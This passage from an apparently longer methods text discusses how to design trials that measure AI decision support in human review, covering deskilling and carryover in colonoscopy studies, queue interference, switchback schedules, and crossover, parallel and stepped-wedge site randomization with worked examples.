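Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raises workload as an objection in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors find less. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room to take diagnostic patients from the waiting list. At least some of the extra procedures therefore replaced screening examinations that the study didn't count, which weakens the objection. The suspension is still a problem because it changed which patients came.

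Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose one such change, which they call skill reallocation. Endoscopists who can count on the program to mark polyps may watch each frame less closely and concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall. In another letter in the same issue, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite eye-tracking research in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less when the program was on, and infer that endoscopists wait for its marks instead of searching.

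In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for trials that attend closely to control conditions and the passage of time. Sánchez (2026) reviews AI's effects on doctors' diagnostic performance in *Augmentation or erosion?* and also concludes that such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

If the fall is real, the estimated effect of AI depends heavily on the trial design. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on AI days, about three points more than on AI-free days in the same months and about three points fewer than before the program arrived. A trial that randomizes days would estimate that AI raises detection by about three points, whereas a comparison with endoscopists who had never used it would show a drop of about three points. A two-period crossover with these rates and a lasting loss would estimate roughly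 no effect, because $\tau$ is −3, $\lambda$ is −6 and $\tau - \lambda/2$ is zero. Chance could explain either three-point difference, so these figures only illustrate how much the designs' estimates can differ.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same thing has happened elsewhere, and that randomized trials have overstated the benefit of AI in colonoscopy because endoscopists in the control arm were also using it on other patients. Zhou replies that one would have to check each trial to see whether those endoscopists had been exposed to AI. The same doubt applies to the Danish trial that alternated fortnights with and without AI, if the same endoscopists worked in both.

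### Norwegian endoscopists after AI

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured the performance of 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had the AI program, while they had it and after it was taken away. Each endoscopist aimed to perform at least 100 colonoscopies in each period, and together they performed 5,013. The outcome was the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

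| Group | Before | With the program | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group did better while the program was on, but neither group's rate afterwards differed significantly from its rate before. Most of the inexperienced group's apparent gain afterwards, to 36.3%, came from a change in who did the colonoscopies. The three trainees with the highest starting rates performed 41% of the group's colonoscopies before the program and 71% after it. When the researchers allowed for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were just 3% higher than at the start.

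Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so the effect of the program cannot be separated from the effect of time. Among the inexperienced endoscopists, the average colonoscopy in the last phase took place about 17 months after the average one in the first. Trainees normally improve over such a period, which could hide a loss of skill.

The result also doesn't rule out deskilling. For the experienced group, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. Its lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Polish researchers used a different outcome, counting adenomas of any size, but on these figures the two studies don't contradict each other.

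Pedersen and colleagues suggest how both could be right. The Polish endoscopists had used the program a day or a few days earlier, while the Norwegians had given it up, so the loss may disappear once the program is gone. That would make it a carryover that fades, a habit of waiting for the marks. However, the Norwegian researchers averaged over a phase lasting months, in which a dip of two or three weeks would barely show. Comparing the first colonoscopies after removal with later ones in their data might still reveal one.

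A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years at one centre where some examinations used AI and others did not. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved, and the others did not change. Over three years, endoscopists could have improved for other reasons, and the research team included developers of the AI program.

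*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, notes that endoscopists found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the program as with it, and suggests that the program distracts them with trivial growths. But an experienced endoscopist should seldom overlook half of all invasive cancers, so sicker patients may have been examined without AI more often, despite the researchers' efforts to match the two groups. If so, the comparison of detection rates without AI over the three years is also in doubt.

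There is some evidence that beginners gain skill by training with computer-aided detection. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that endoscopists who trained with it later performed better colonoscopies, but the comparison included only six people.

### Customer-service agents during outages

Outside medicine, workers seem to have kept a skill they learned from AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested what to write to customers. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the less experienced and less skilled agents gained most.

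The assistant occasionally broke down. During these outages, agents who had been using it were still more productive than before they got it. The gains were largest among those who had used it longer and followed its suggestions closely. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* adds that these agents also outperformed colleagues who had never had the assistant. Because the outages came without warning, agents could not save easy customers for them. But agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and those who followed them closely may have been quick learners anyway.

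An outage is more like an AI-free day in Poland than like the last phase in Norway, because the agents had been using the system until moments before. Yet the agents kept a benefit, while the endoscopists in Poland seem to have done worse. This may be because an agent can remember a good answer and reuse it, whereas an endoscopist learns little about finding the next polyp from seeing one marked.

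In a crossover, the agents' experience with the assistant would lead the trial to underestimate its benefit. If the assistant raised output by 15% and agents kept a third of that gain after losing it, the estimate would be 12.5%. The office could also measure carryover deliberately. At the end of a trial that randomizes reviewers, it could hide the algorithm from everyone for some days and compare the two groups on unaided work. Since everyone would be working under the same conditions, any difference beyond chance would be carryover from the earlier arms. With ten reviewers in each group, the office would detect only a large difference.

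### Opinions that form early

Unlike skill, a reviewer's trust in an algorithm has no direct effect on cases where the algorithm is hidden. A Dane County commissioner who had come to distrust the score, for example, could not act on that distrust when there was no printout. Trust matters when both arms show the algorithm, as in the benefits office, or when a hidden algorithm is shown again in a later period.

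Early mistakes can shape a user's opinion of an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. These experiments were brief, so it is unclear how long such an opinion lasts in someone who uses the same system every day.

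Raji and Liu's low trust model, in which reliance falls as the share of observed mistakes rises, gives a rough idea of how long early mistakes affect trust. Suppose an algorithm is wrong 10% of the time but makes five mistakes in a reviewer's first ten claims. The reviewer then remembers an error rate of 50%. If the algorithm performs as usual after that, the remembered rate falls to 14% after 100 claims and 10.4% after 1,000. If memory instead fades as in Wang and Baiocchi's model, with each claim's weight falling by 10% whenever a new one arrives, the first ten claims have practically no influence after another 50. At ten claims a day, an unlucky first day would matter for about a week if memory fades and for a month or two if it doesn't.

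Both calculations assume that the reviewer keeps looking at the algorithm's output. A reviewer who gives up on the algorithm after the first ten claims may go on believing that it is wrong half of the time, and no washout would help because the reviewer sees no further evidence. Likewise, a better system could not have changed the minds of the Swiss caseworkers who never opened the predictions.

The office can reduce the problem before the trial starts by having all reviewers practise on the same set of old claims, in which the algorithm is wrong as often as it is in normal work. They then begin with a similar and roughly accurate opinion of the algorithm. Budzyń and colleagues took a related step when they excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the program arrived. This removed the period when endoscopists were getting used to the program from the data, but endoscopists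 kept any opinion they formed during it.

### Reading the same scan twice

Researchers often test image-reading software by having the same radiologists read the same scans with and without it, half starting with the software and half without. In these studies, the washout also gives radiologists time to forget the scans. A radiologist who remembers a scan, or where the software marked a tumour on it, will do better the second time for that reason alone.

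The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on clinical studies of software that marks suspicious spots on radiology images recommends at least four weeks between the two readings of the same images. The agency asks companies that want a shorter gap for data showing that it doesn't bias the results. The gap is meant to keep radiologists from remembering the images, and four weeks is plausibly long enough for that, since they will usually have read many other scans in the meantime.

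There is no basis for assuming that a four-week washout is long enough for changes in skill or trust to fade. A radiologist who learned from the software's marks that he tends to miss faint specks of calcium will still look for them a month later, and the study will understate the software's benefit by half of the improvement he retained. The colonoscopy studies don't establish a better washout length. In the Polish study, the AI was never absent for longer than a run of AI-free days, and the Norwegian researchers didn't report weekly changes in detection after removing it.

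Researchers can check for a lasting effect by comparing only the first readings, before anyone has switched. At that point half of the radiologists have the software and half don't, as in a trial that randomizes reviewers. This comparison is unbiased, but it loses the main advantage of the crossover, which is that each radiologist is compared with themselves.

The radiologist can also read each scan unaided and then turn on the marks immediately, as radiologists did with high-scoring scans in the Swedish mammography trial. This needs no gap between readings, but as with claims where reviewers make their own decision first, the first look may be careless, which makes the software seem more useful than it is.

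## Randomizing shifts, days or weeks

The cases in an office compete for its reviewers' time, so speeding up or slowing down some cases changes how long the others wait. Randomizing cases, or reviewers who share a queue, lets this interference cross between arms. Randomizing periods can prevent that, because the whole office works under one arm at a time.

### Cases that wait for each other

Suppose the benefits office now tests using its algorithm to mark urgent claims so that reviewers decide them first. One morning 200 claims are waiting, exactly enough to fill an eight-hour day, and the algorithm marks 40 of them. If reviewers ignore the marks and take claims in random order, the average claim waits four hours. If they start with the 40 urgent claims, those wait 48 minutes on average, and the rest wait longer than they would in random order.

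In a case-level trial, the software would mark only the 20 or so urgent claims in the treatment arm. Those would move ahead of all other claims, including the 20 or so urgent ones in the control arm.

| Average wait | No marks | All urgent claims marked | Case-level trial, treatment arm | Case-level trial, control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent claims | 4 h 00 | 0 h 48 | 0 h 24 | 4 h 24 |
| Other claims | 4 h 00 | 4 h 48 | 4 h 24 | 4 h 24 |
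| All claims | 4 h 00 | 4 h 00 | 3 h 36 | 4 h 24 |

The trial would show that marking saves an urgent claim four hours, when full rollout would save it 3 hours 12 minutes. The error is worse for claims as a whole, because the trial would show an average saving of 48 minutes even though marking changes only the order of the work and can't shorten the average wait. Unlike a control arm that has partly learned the treatment, which can only hide an effect, a shared queue can produce an apparent effect where there is none, because the treated claims gain time at the expense of the control claims.

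If the office randomizes days, reviewers start with all 40 urgent claims on treatment days and none of them on control days. Comparing the two kinds of day gives the right answer as long as reviewers finish each day's claims the same day.

Workload can also distort a comparison of human review with automation. Suppose the office sends half of its claims to reviewers and lets the algorithm decide the rest alone. The reviewers now get 100 claims a day and can spend 96 minutes on each instead of 48. If the extra time cuts their error rate from 10% to 8%, and the algorithm alone is wrong 11% of the time, human review will appear to prevent three errors per 100 claims, but reviewing every claim would prevent only one. If the office randomized days instead, the reviewers would handle all 200 claims on review days and have 48 minutes for each. Assigning only ten reviewers to the original trial would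 also keep the time per claim at 48 minutes.

Staffing levels matter even when treated cases compete only with each other for staff time. Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, study programmes in which a limited staff helps people who need it at unpredictable times. Their main example is Keheala, a service in Kenya that asks tuberculosis patients to confirm daily that they have taken their medicine and has staff contact those who don't. If many patients lapse at once, some have to wait. The paper shows that with a fixed number of staff, the treatment effect starts to shrink once enrolment passes a threshold. The trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, first rises and then falls as more patients join.

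The benefits office would run into the same limit if one senior reviewer had to settle every disagreement between a reviewer and the algorithm. If she can settle 20 a day and one claim in ten produces a disagreement, she can keep up with 200 claims a day. At 400 claims a day, she settles only half of the disagreements, so the average benefit per claim halves. A trial with 400 claims a day would be no more likely to detect the benefit than one with 100, because quadrupling the claims halves both the random error and the effect.

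Randomizing days would not remove this limit, because the senior reviewer would be overloaded on every treatment day. The trial has to have the same number of reviewers per case as the agency plans for full rollout. Boutilier and colleagues recommend that researchers report how quickly people got the service, so that readers can tell an ineffective programme from an understaffed one.

*Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* (2023) studies queues whose capacity is already fixed, which is closer to the benefits office's situation. Boutilier and colleagues describe it as the work most similar to their own, and note that it uses knowledge of how the queue behaves to get more precise estimates.

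### A switchback trial by hand

A *switchback design* switches the same workplace between arms at randomly chosen times. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces the idea to research on dairy cows in the 1930s and 1940s, in which the same cow alternated between diets. Ride-hailing companies now use it to test prices, because changing fares for some of a city's drivers would also affect business for the rest.

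The design has to allow for carryover, because an office that worked own-decision-first yesterday may start today with a backlog. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, assume that an arm's influence lasts for a known number of periods, $m$. If the period is a working day and $m = 2$, Wednesday's outcomes depend on the arms used on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, but not on the previous Friday's arm.

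The office divides the trial into *blocks*, which are runs of consecutive days. At the start of each block the software tosses a fair coin, and everyone works under the resulting arm until the block ends. Neighbouring blocks will often get the same arm.

In the analysis, the office counts a day only if the arm was the same on that day and on the $m$ days before it. Those are the days that show what an arm does once the other arm's influence has gone. Since some days are less likely than others to meet this condition, the office gives them more weight. Let $T$ be the number of days and $Y_t$ the error rate on day $t$. Let $A_t$ be 1 if the office worked own-decision-first on day $t$ and on all of the $m$ days before, and 0 otherwise, and let $B_t$ be the same for algorithm-first review. The estimate is

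$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{T-m} \sum_{t=m+1}^{T} Y_t \left[ \frac{A_t}{\Pr(A_t = 1)} - \frac{B_t}{\Pr(B_t = 1)} \right].$$

If blocks are very short, few days follow $m$ days of the same arm, so the office throws most of its data away. Very long blocks avoid this, but they leave few coin tosses, so the arms may differ by chance. Bojinov and colleagues prove that when $T$ is a multiple of $m$ and at least $4m$, the best schedule has first and last blocks of $2m$ periods, and any blocks in between last $m$ periods. This schedule minimizes the expected squared error in the worst case, where outcomes can take any values within fixed bounds.

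For $T = 12$ and $m = 2$, the software tosses a coin at the start of days 1, 5, 7 and 9. Suppose the results are own-decision-first, algorithm-first, algorithm-first and own-decision-first.

| Days | Arm | Days that count | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Own-decision-first | 3 and 4 | 2 |
| 5–6 | Algorithm-first | none | – |
| 7–8 | Algorithm-first | 7 and 8 | 4 |
| 9–12 | Own-decision-first | 11 and 12 | 2 |

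Days 1 and 2 don't count because part of their history predates the trial. Days 5 and 6 don't count because they come too soon after day 4, when the office was still working own-decision-first. Days 7 and 8 count because the coin came up the same way twice, so they follow two algorithm-first days. Days 9 and 10 don't count because they come too soon after another switch.

Days 3 and 4 depend on a single toss, so they had a one-in-two chance of counting as own-decision-first days, and their weight is 2. Days 7 and 8 count as algorithm-first days only if two tosses both come up algorithm-first. That had a one-in-four chance, so their weight is 4.

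If the error rate is 8% on the own-decision-first days that count and 10% on the algorithm-first days that count, the estimate is

$$\frac{2(8+8+8+8) - 4(10+10)}{10} = -1.6$$

percentage points. The true effect is −2. The formula gives exactly −2 on average over the 16 possible results of the four tosses, but any one result can be far off. If all four tosses came up own-decision-first, it would give an absurd +25.6. In a trial this short, the office would do better to divide each arm's weighted total by that arm's own weights, which gives 8% and 10% here and the correct difference. The price is a small bias in general.

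Under this schedule, an average of seven of the ten days from day 3 onwards count. If the office tossed a coin every morning, a day would count only when its toss matched those of the two days before, and an average of 2.5 days would count. In a simulated trial of 120 periods with $m = 2$, Bojinov and colleagues found an expected squared error of 26.8 for the best schedule, 27.9 for blocks of three periods throughout, and 33.7 for a toss in every period. An office that gets the block length roughly right therefore loses very little.

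### How long carryover lasts

The office has to choose $m$ before the trial, and guessing too high is safer than guessing too low. Bojinov and colleagues simulated a treatment with a total effect of 3, spread evenly over the current period and the next two, so the true $m$ was 2. The estimates averaged 3.0 when the analysis assumed $m = 2$ or $m = 3$, although the variance was 50% higher with $m = 3$. They averaged 2.0 when it assumed $m = 1$, because the analysis missed a third of the effect.

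They also describe a way to estimate $m$ by running two trials that assume different values and checking whether the results agree. In their simulations, 1,020 periods were too few to reject the false claim that $m$ was at most 1 ($p = 0.16$), but 2,010 were enough ($p = 0.04$). They recommend more than $100m$ periods per trial, which means over 200 days for a two-day carryover. The benefits office has only 100 days, so it would have to choose $m$ by judgment.

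This design fails when carryover is long. If carryover lasts 20 days, the best schedule for a 100-day trial has only three coin tosses. All three have a one in four chance of landing the same way, which would put the whole trial under one condition and leave nothing to compare. A lasting change in skill is worse, because no block is long enough for it to wear off.

The carryover from a backlog may grow with the length of the block. Suppose that reviewers working overtime can decide up to 220 claims a day algorithm-first, and that 200 new claims arrive every day. Own-decision-first review takes 20% longer, so they can decide only about 183 claims a day that way. One own-decision-first day leaves about 17 claims undecided, which one algorithm-first day can clear. Five own-decision-first days in a row leave about 83, which take more than four algorithm-first days to clear.

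Under full rollout, that backlog would never stop growing. The office has to decide how many reviewers it would hire to keep up before it can ask how own-decision-first review would affect waiting times.

Hu and Wager instead assume that carryover fades at a steady rate but never fully disappears. They explicitly exclude effects that build up, such as this backlog. Under their assumption, the error of an ordinary switchback trial shrinks no faster than $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes a trial at least eight times as long. If researchers discard the first few periods after each switch as a washout, the error shrinks almost as fast as $T^{-1/2}$, and halving it takes a trial a little more than four times as long.

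The table shows how discarding data from the start of every block works in the benefits office if half of the previous arm's influence disappears each day. Half of the change appears on the first day under a new arm, three quarters on the second, and so on. The software assigns each block to an arm by coin toss, and the true gain is 2 percentage points.

| Block length | Gain with nothing discarded | First day discarded | First two days discarded |
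|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.00 | – | – |
| 5 days | 1.61 | 1.77 | 1.85 |
| 10 days | 1.80 | 1.89 | 1.94 |

Discarding two days from each five-day block removes about three fifths of the bias, but also two fifths of the claims. The discarded days may not be typical either. If every block starts on a Monday, discarding the first day removes every Monday, and the simple estimate applies only to the other four days of the week. Hu and Wager also give a weighted estimator that corrects for this and covers the whole trial.

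### Several workplaces on different schedules

When a whole workplace switches between arms together, a bad day affects only the arm in use that day, but when several workplaces follow different schedules, each day's conditions affect both arms. Missault, Masoero and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation*, propose such a design for products in an online shop. Each product spends half of its days in the treatment arm, and half of the products are in that arm on any day. A simple way to achieve this balance is to draw random schedules, each split evenly between the arms, for half of the products and give the other half the opposite schedules.

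They tested the design by adding artificial effects to 14 days of real sales data. When the effect came partly on the day of treatment and partly on the next, and the analysis allowed for one day of carryover, the balanced design missed the effect in 7% of simulations, compared with 29% for unbalanced schedules and 67% when each product stayed in one arm throughout. Allowing for carryover was essential, because the balanced design found practically nothing when the whole effect came a day late and the analysis ignored this.

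Missault and colleagues state that the gain in precision depends on the units not affecting each other. Reviewers who share a queue do affect each other, so the design suits an agency with several offices, each with its own queue and staff.

### Chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts

The LungIMPACT trial randomized days at five hospital trusts in England to test an AI program that reorders radiologists' work. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, report on 93,326 chest X-rays that general practitioners requested between July 2023 and December 2024. On prioritization days, but not on other days, the program sent a notification to the reporting worklist when it suspected an abnormality, so that staff could report that X-ray immediately. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff at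 the five sites and write in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* that the trial randomized five weekdays in each fortnight.

In both arms, whoever reported the X-ray had access to the program's marks, so the trial tested the effect of the order of the work, not of having AI.

| Outcome | Prioritization on | Prioritization off |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays analysed | 45,987 | 47,339 |
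| Median time to report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| Median time to a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Median time to a CT scan, scans within 14 days only | 8 days | 8 days |
| Median time to a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

Reports came sooner, but patients did not get CT scans significantly sooner (the ratio of times between the arms was 0.97, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.02), and the 558 patients with lung cancer did not begin treatment sooner. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals in this setting should not install the prioritization feature. They suggest that the faster reports were still too slow to change what happened next, and that the hospitals had limited capacity to report immediately and arrange further tests.

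The published figures also suggest two problems with the design. Both are inferences, not findings of the trial.

One-day periods were probably too short for the queue to clear. With median reporting times of 34 and 47 hours, more than half of the X-rays in each arm were still waiting a full day after staff had taken them. If five of the ten weekdays in a fortnight were drawn at random without restriction, the next working day had a five in nine chance of being in the other arm. Tuesday's flagged X-rays could then overtake Monday's ordinary ones on the same worklist, as the marked claims did in the benefits office. Some of the 13-hour difference may therefore be delay that flagged X-rays caused for patients in the other arm.

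Cases that stay in the queue from one block to the next also break an assumption of the switchback method. Bojinov and colleagues assume that an outcome never depends on later assignments. But if an X-ray from Monday is still in the queue on Tuesday, its waiting time depends on Tuesday's arm. Discarding the first days of each block doesn't help, because the affected X-rays come from the last days.

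Crossing is less likely to explain the lack of any effect on CT scans, because X-rays that overtake others widen the gap between the arms. It could have hidden a benefit only if ordinary X-rays were also handled faster, for example if staff who cleared flagged X-rays quickly also sped up on the rest.

The analysis also seems to have treated the X-rays as independent. Woznitza and colleagues compared the arms with t-tests on the logarithms of the times and describe no adjustment for clustering by day. A staff shortage can delay all of a day's X-rays, so the true margins of error are probably wider than the published ones, depending on how much days differ. For the main outcomes, a correction would leave the differences non-significant but widen the range of benefits the trial can't rule out.

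The researchers compare waiting times among people who had a CT scan, but clustering matters more for a result they don't emphasize, the number of people who had one. Within 14 days of the X-ray, 1,452 of 42,833 patients (3.4%) had a scan in the prioritization arm, and 1,314 of 44,112 (3.0%) in the other. If patients were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one trial in a thousand. But patients from the same day are not independent, and this is one of many comparisons a reader could pick out, so the gap is only a hint that prioritization got a few more people scanned. An analysis by day could test this.

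An earlier trial by some of the same researchers had far less crossing. Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, randomized half-day sessions at one London hospital. The trial used no AI. In half the sessions, specially trained radiographers reported each X-ray before the patient left, and offered a CT scan the same day if they suspected cancer. In the others, they had 24 hours to report. The median reporting time was under an hour in the immediate arm and one hour in the standard arm, so most X-rays were finished within the session they started in.

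The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days without. Only 49 patients had cancer, so the size of the difference is uncertain ($p = 0.03$). The offer of a scan before patients went home probably explains the month's difference, since reporting an hour sooner can't. LungIMPACT did not require its hospitals to make that offer. The London trial may have had a queue at the scanning stage, because same-day scans use slots that patients from other sessions might have had.

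### Weekdays, staffing and postponed cases

Periods differ in ways that individual cases mostly don't. For example, Mondays bring the weekend's post, and staff take leave in August. LungIMPACT randomized days to reduce the influence of staffing and capacity, but randomizing days evens out such differences more slowly than randomizing cases does.

If the benefits office assigns 50 of its 100 days to each arm at random, one arm will typically get 12 of the 20 Mondays and the other 8. If the error rate is five points higher on Mondays, this imbalance alone creates a 0.4-point difference between the arms, a fifth of the effect the office wants to measure. The office can avoid this by randomizing within each fortnight so that each arm gets one Monday, one Tuesday, and so on. Drawing any five of the ten days at random would put both Mondays in the same arm in 44% of fortnights. Randomizing whole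 weeks balances the weekdays automatically, but a 100-day trial has only 20 weeks.

The office should also balance seasons and staffing across the arms. It could pair weeks with similar numbers of reviewers on duty and toss a coin to assign the weeks in each pair, just as it paired reviewers with similar error rates. It should count reviewers from the planned rota, because the number who turn up may depend on the arm.

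Each of these restrictions makes the schedule easier to predict. If staff know that the second Monday must be in the opposite arm from the first, they know a week ahead which form of review they will be using. Fixed alternation, which the Danish colonoscopy trial used, is the most predictable schedule. As a compromise, trialists can balance the weekdays over four weeks instead of two, which keeps each day's arm uncertain for longer, and announce the arm only that morning.

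Even if nobody can predict the schedule, reviewers can steer claims between arms once the day has begun. A reviewer who finds own-decision-first review tedious can leave a complicated claim until tomorrow, which may be an algorithm-first day. The office should therefore count each claim in the arm assigned to the day it arrives, whatever happens later, which applies intention to treat to periods. Reviewers will still decide some claims under the other arm, which slightly shrinks the measured gain from own-decision-first review, as swapping claims does in a trial that randomizes reviewers. If the office counted claims by the day of the decision, the postponed difficult claims would fall in the algorithm-first arm and exaggerate the gain.

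If many more claims stay undecided overnight on own-decision-first days, reviewers are either working more slowly or postponing claims. The office can tell which by checking whether the leftover claims are unusually complicated.

### When periods are cleaner than cases

Periods are the better unit when cases compete for reviewers' time, staff finish the cases within the period, and the effects of one period fade quickly. A trial of marking claims as urgent meets these conditions if the benefits office clears its queue every evening. In a hospital where X-rays wait two days for a report, the period should be a week or more, and the researchers should discard the X-rays from the last days before and the first days after each switch.

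This protection matters more in busy workplaces. Stavropoulou and colleagues found that how useful staff thought the prioritization feature was varied with the local workload. Where no X-ray waits long, changing the order saves little time and causes little interference between cases. If cases barely affect each other's waiting times, randomizing cases is better because it balances the arms more quickly and makes the next assignment easier to hide. In colonoscopy, for instance, patients have booked appointments, and an endoscopist can switch a program on or off for each of them. The Danish trial therefore probably gained little from switching by the fortnight.

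How well randomizing periods keeps habits formed in one arm from carrying over into the other depends on how long reviewers remember past cases. Over a whole switchback trial, a reviewer spends about half the time in each arm, just as in a case-level trial. If reviewers give every past case equal weight, as in Raji and Liu's model, their reliance on the algorithm settles at the same middle level in both designs, and randomizing days doesn't help. If each claim's influence falls by 10% with every new one, as in Wang and Baiocchi's model, then after two days of ten claims each, only 12% of the weight in a reviewer's memory comes from before the switch. Two-week blocks with the first two days discarded would remove most of the carryover. For anything reviewers don't forget, such as the pattern of a simple risk score, randomizing periods separates the arms no better than randomizing cases, and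 only randomizing reviewers or larger units will keep them separate.

Returning cases cause a similar difficulty, as in the child-protection trial that randomized days and teams, where some families were reported more than once. LungIMPACT included 93,326 X-rays from 86,945 patients, so its researchers measured waiting times from each patient's first X-ray. This works if the outcome follows soon after that X-ray, but a patient who waits months for a diagnosis may have a later X-ray in the other arm before then.

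## Randomizing sites

Some changes to human review reach everyone in a workplace at once, which makes the site the smallest unit that researchers can randomize. *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System* reports a British trial of software that advises clinicians on muscle and joint problems. Once a general practice had installed the software, every clinician there could open it, so the researchers randomized 19 whole practices. Shared protocols can also make it necessary to randomize whole sites. *Safety and effectiveness of the early-onset sepsis calculator to reduce antibiotic exposure* reports a Dutch trial of a calculator that estimates a newborn's risk of sepsis, to help doctors decide whether to start antibiotics. The researchers randomized ten hospitals because the decision is urgent and using several protocols in one hospital would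 have caused contamination between them.

A change can also alter how much staff time the whole workplace needs. In the benefits office, own-decision-first review takes 20% longer, so handling 200 claims a day would take 32 more hours of reviewers' time, or four more reviewers. It also leads to fewer mistakes and so fewer appeals. Suppose claimants appeal a quarter of wrong decisions, and each appeal takes a reviewer four hours. The office would then get four appeals a day instead of five, which saves half a reviewer's time. If the office randomized claims, both arms would share the extra staff and the saved hours. If it randomized days, appeals would arrive months later, under whichever arm was in use that day. To measure the whole effect, the agency that runs the office would have to randomize offices. Suppose the agency has eight offices.

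### Sites that stay in one arm

In a *parallel* design, each site stays in one arm for the whole trial. Four of the eight offices would use own-decision-first review and four would use algorithm-first review. The effect is the difference in outcomes between the two groups over the same dates, so a change in the law or a run of hard claims affects both groups alike. If offices don't influence each other, this comparison estimates the full-rollout effect.

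*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 205 British general practices between October 2023 and May 2024. Of these, 96 practices with 701,933 registered patients were assigned to use an AI stethoscope, and 109 practices with 851,242 were assigned to carry on as usual. The device records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity. Three algorithms then give yes or no answers, one each for a weakly pumping heart, an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and valve disease. Clinicians decided whom to examine and how to act on the answers.

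The main outcome was the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in patients' records. After 12 months, the rate in the stethoscope practices was 0.94 times the rate in the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.02. The trial therefore practically rules out a sizeable increase in detection from giving practices the device.

Low use is a likely explanation. Clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations with the device, about 18 for every 1,000 registered patients. In NIHR Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries*, Kelshiker says some practices used it less over time because it added steps to routine care and fitted poorly with their record systems. Clinicians found nearly twice as many new cases of heart failure among the patients they examined with it. But clinicians chose those patients, presumably often because they were breathless or tired,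 and such patients are more likely to have heart failure anyway. Only the comparison of whole practices is randomized, and it measures the effect of offering the device rather than using it.

### Sites that cross over

Sites, like reviewers, can also cross over between arms. Lasting differences between sites then cancel out, and so do changes over time if equal numbers of sites follow each order of arms.

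*Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Novak, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind that began recruiting in January 2026. A program marks possible fractures on X-rays for emergency staff at four English hospital trusts. The trusts are grouped into three clusters, and each cluster has the program on and off in alternate months for six months. The researchers randomized which condition came first, but rejected any draw that started all three clusters in the same condition.

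With three clusters, the effect of time doesn't cancel completely. A cluster that starts with the program has it in months 1, 3 and 5, on average one month earlier than its months without it. If mistakes fall steadily as new doctors gain experience, this order makes the program look slightly worse than it is, and the opposite order makes it look slightly better. Two clusters must follow one order and one the other, so a simple average of the three is off by a third of one month's change in mistakes. Estimating a separate level of mistakes for each month removes this error.

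Carryover is harder to remove, and it biases the estimate more here than in the two-period crossover of reviewers, where the bias was half of any lasting effect. If emergency doctors keep some of what the marks teach them, clusters that start with the program carry that benefit into all three of their months without it, and the other clusters carry it into two of the three. The trial would therefore understate the program's effect by about five sixths of the lasting benefit. The measurement of mistakes may instead favour the program, because the researchers judge the emergency doctor's reading against the final report, whose writer can also see the program's marks. If the marks sway both people, they will agree more often in the months with the program, whether or not patients get better care.

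### One-way switching and the passage of time

In a *stepped-wedge* design, all sites start in the control arm and switch to the treatment at different times, in random order, and none switches back. The design can be used even when reviewers retain what they learn from the treatment, because they never go back to reviewing control cases. The drawback is that treated cases come later, on average, than untreated ones.

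In a hypothetical three-month trial, office A switches to own-decision-first review at the start of month 2, and office B at the start of month 3. The new review has no effect, but errors fall in both offices, from 10% in month 1 to 9% in month 2 and 8% in month 3. The error rate averages 8.3% over the three office-months under the new review and 9.7% over the three under the old one. Anyone who simply compared these averages would wrongly attribute the 1.3-point difference to the new review.

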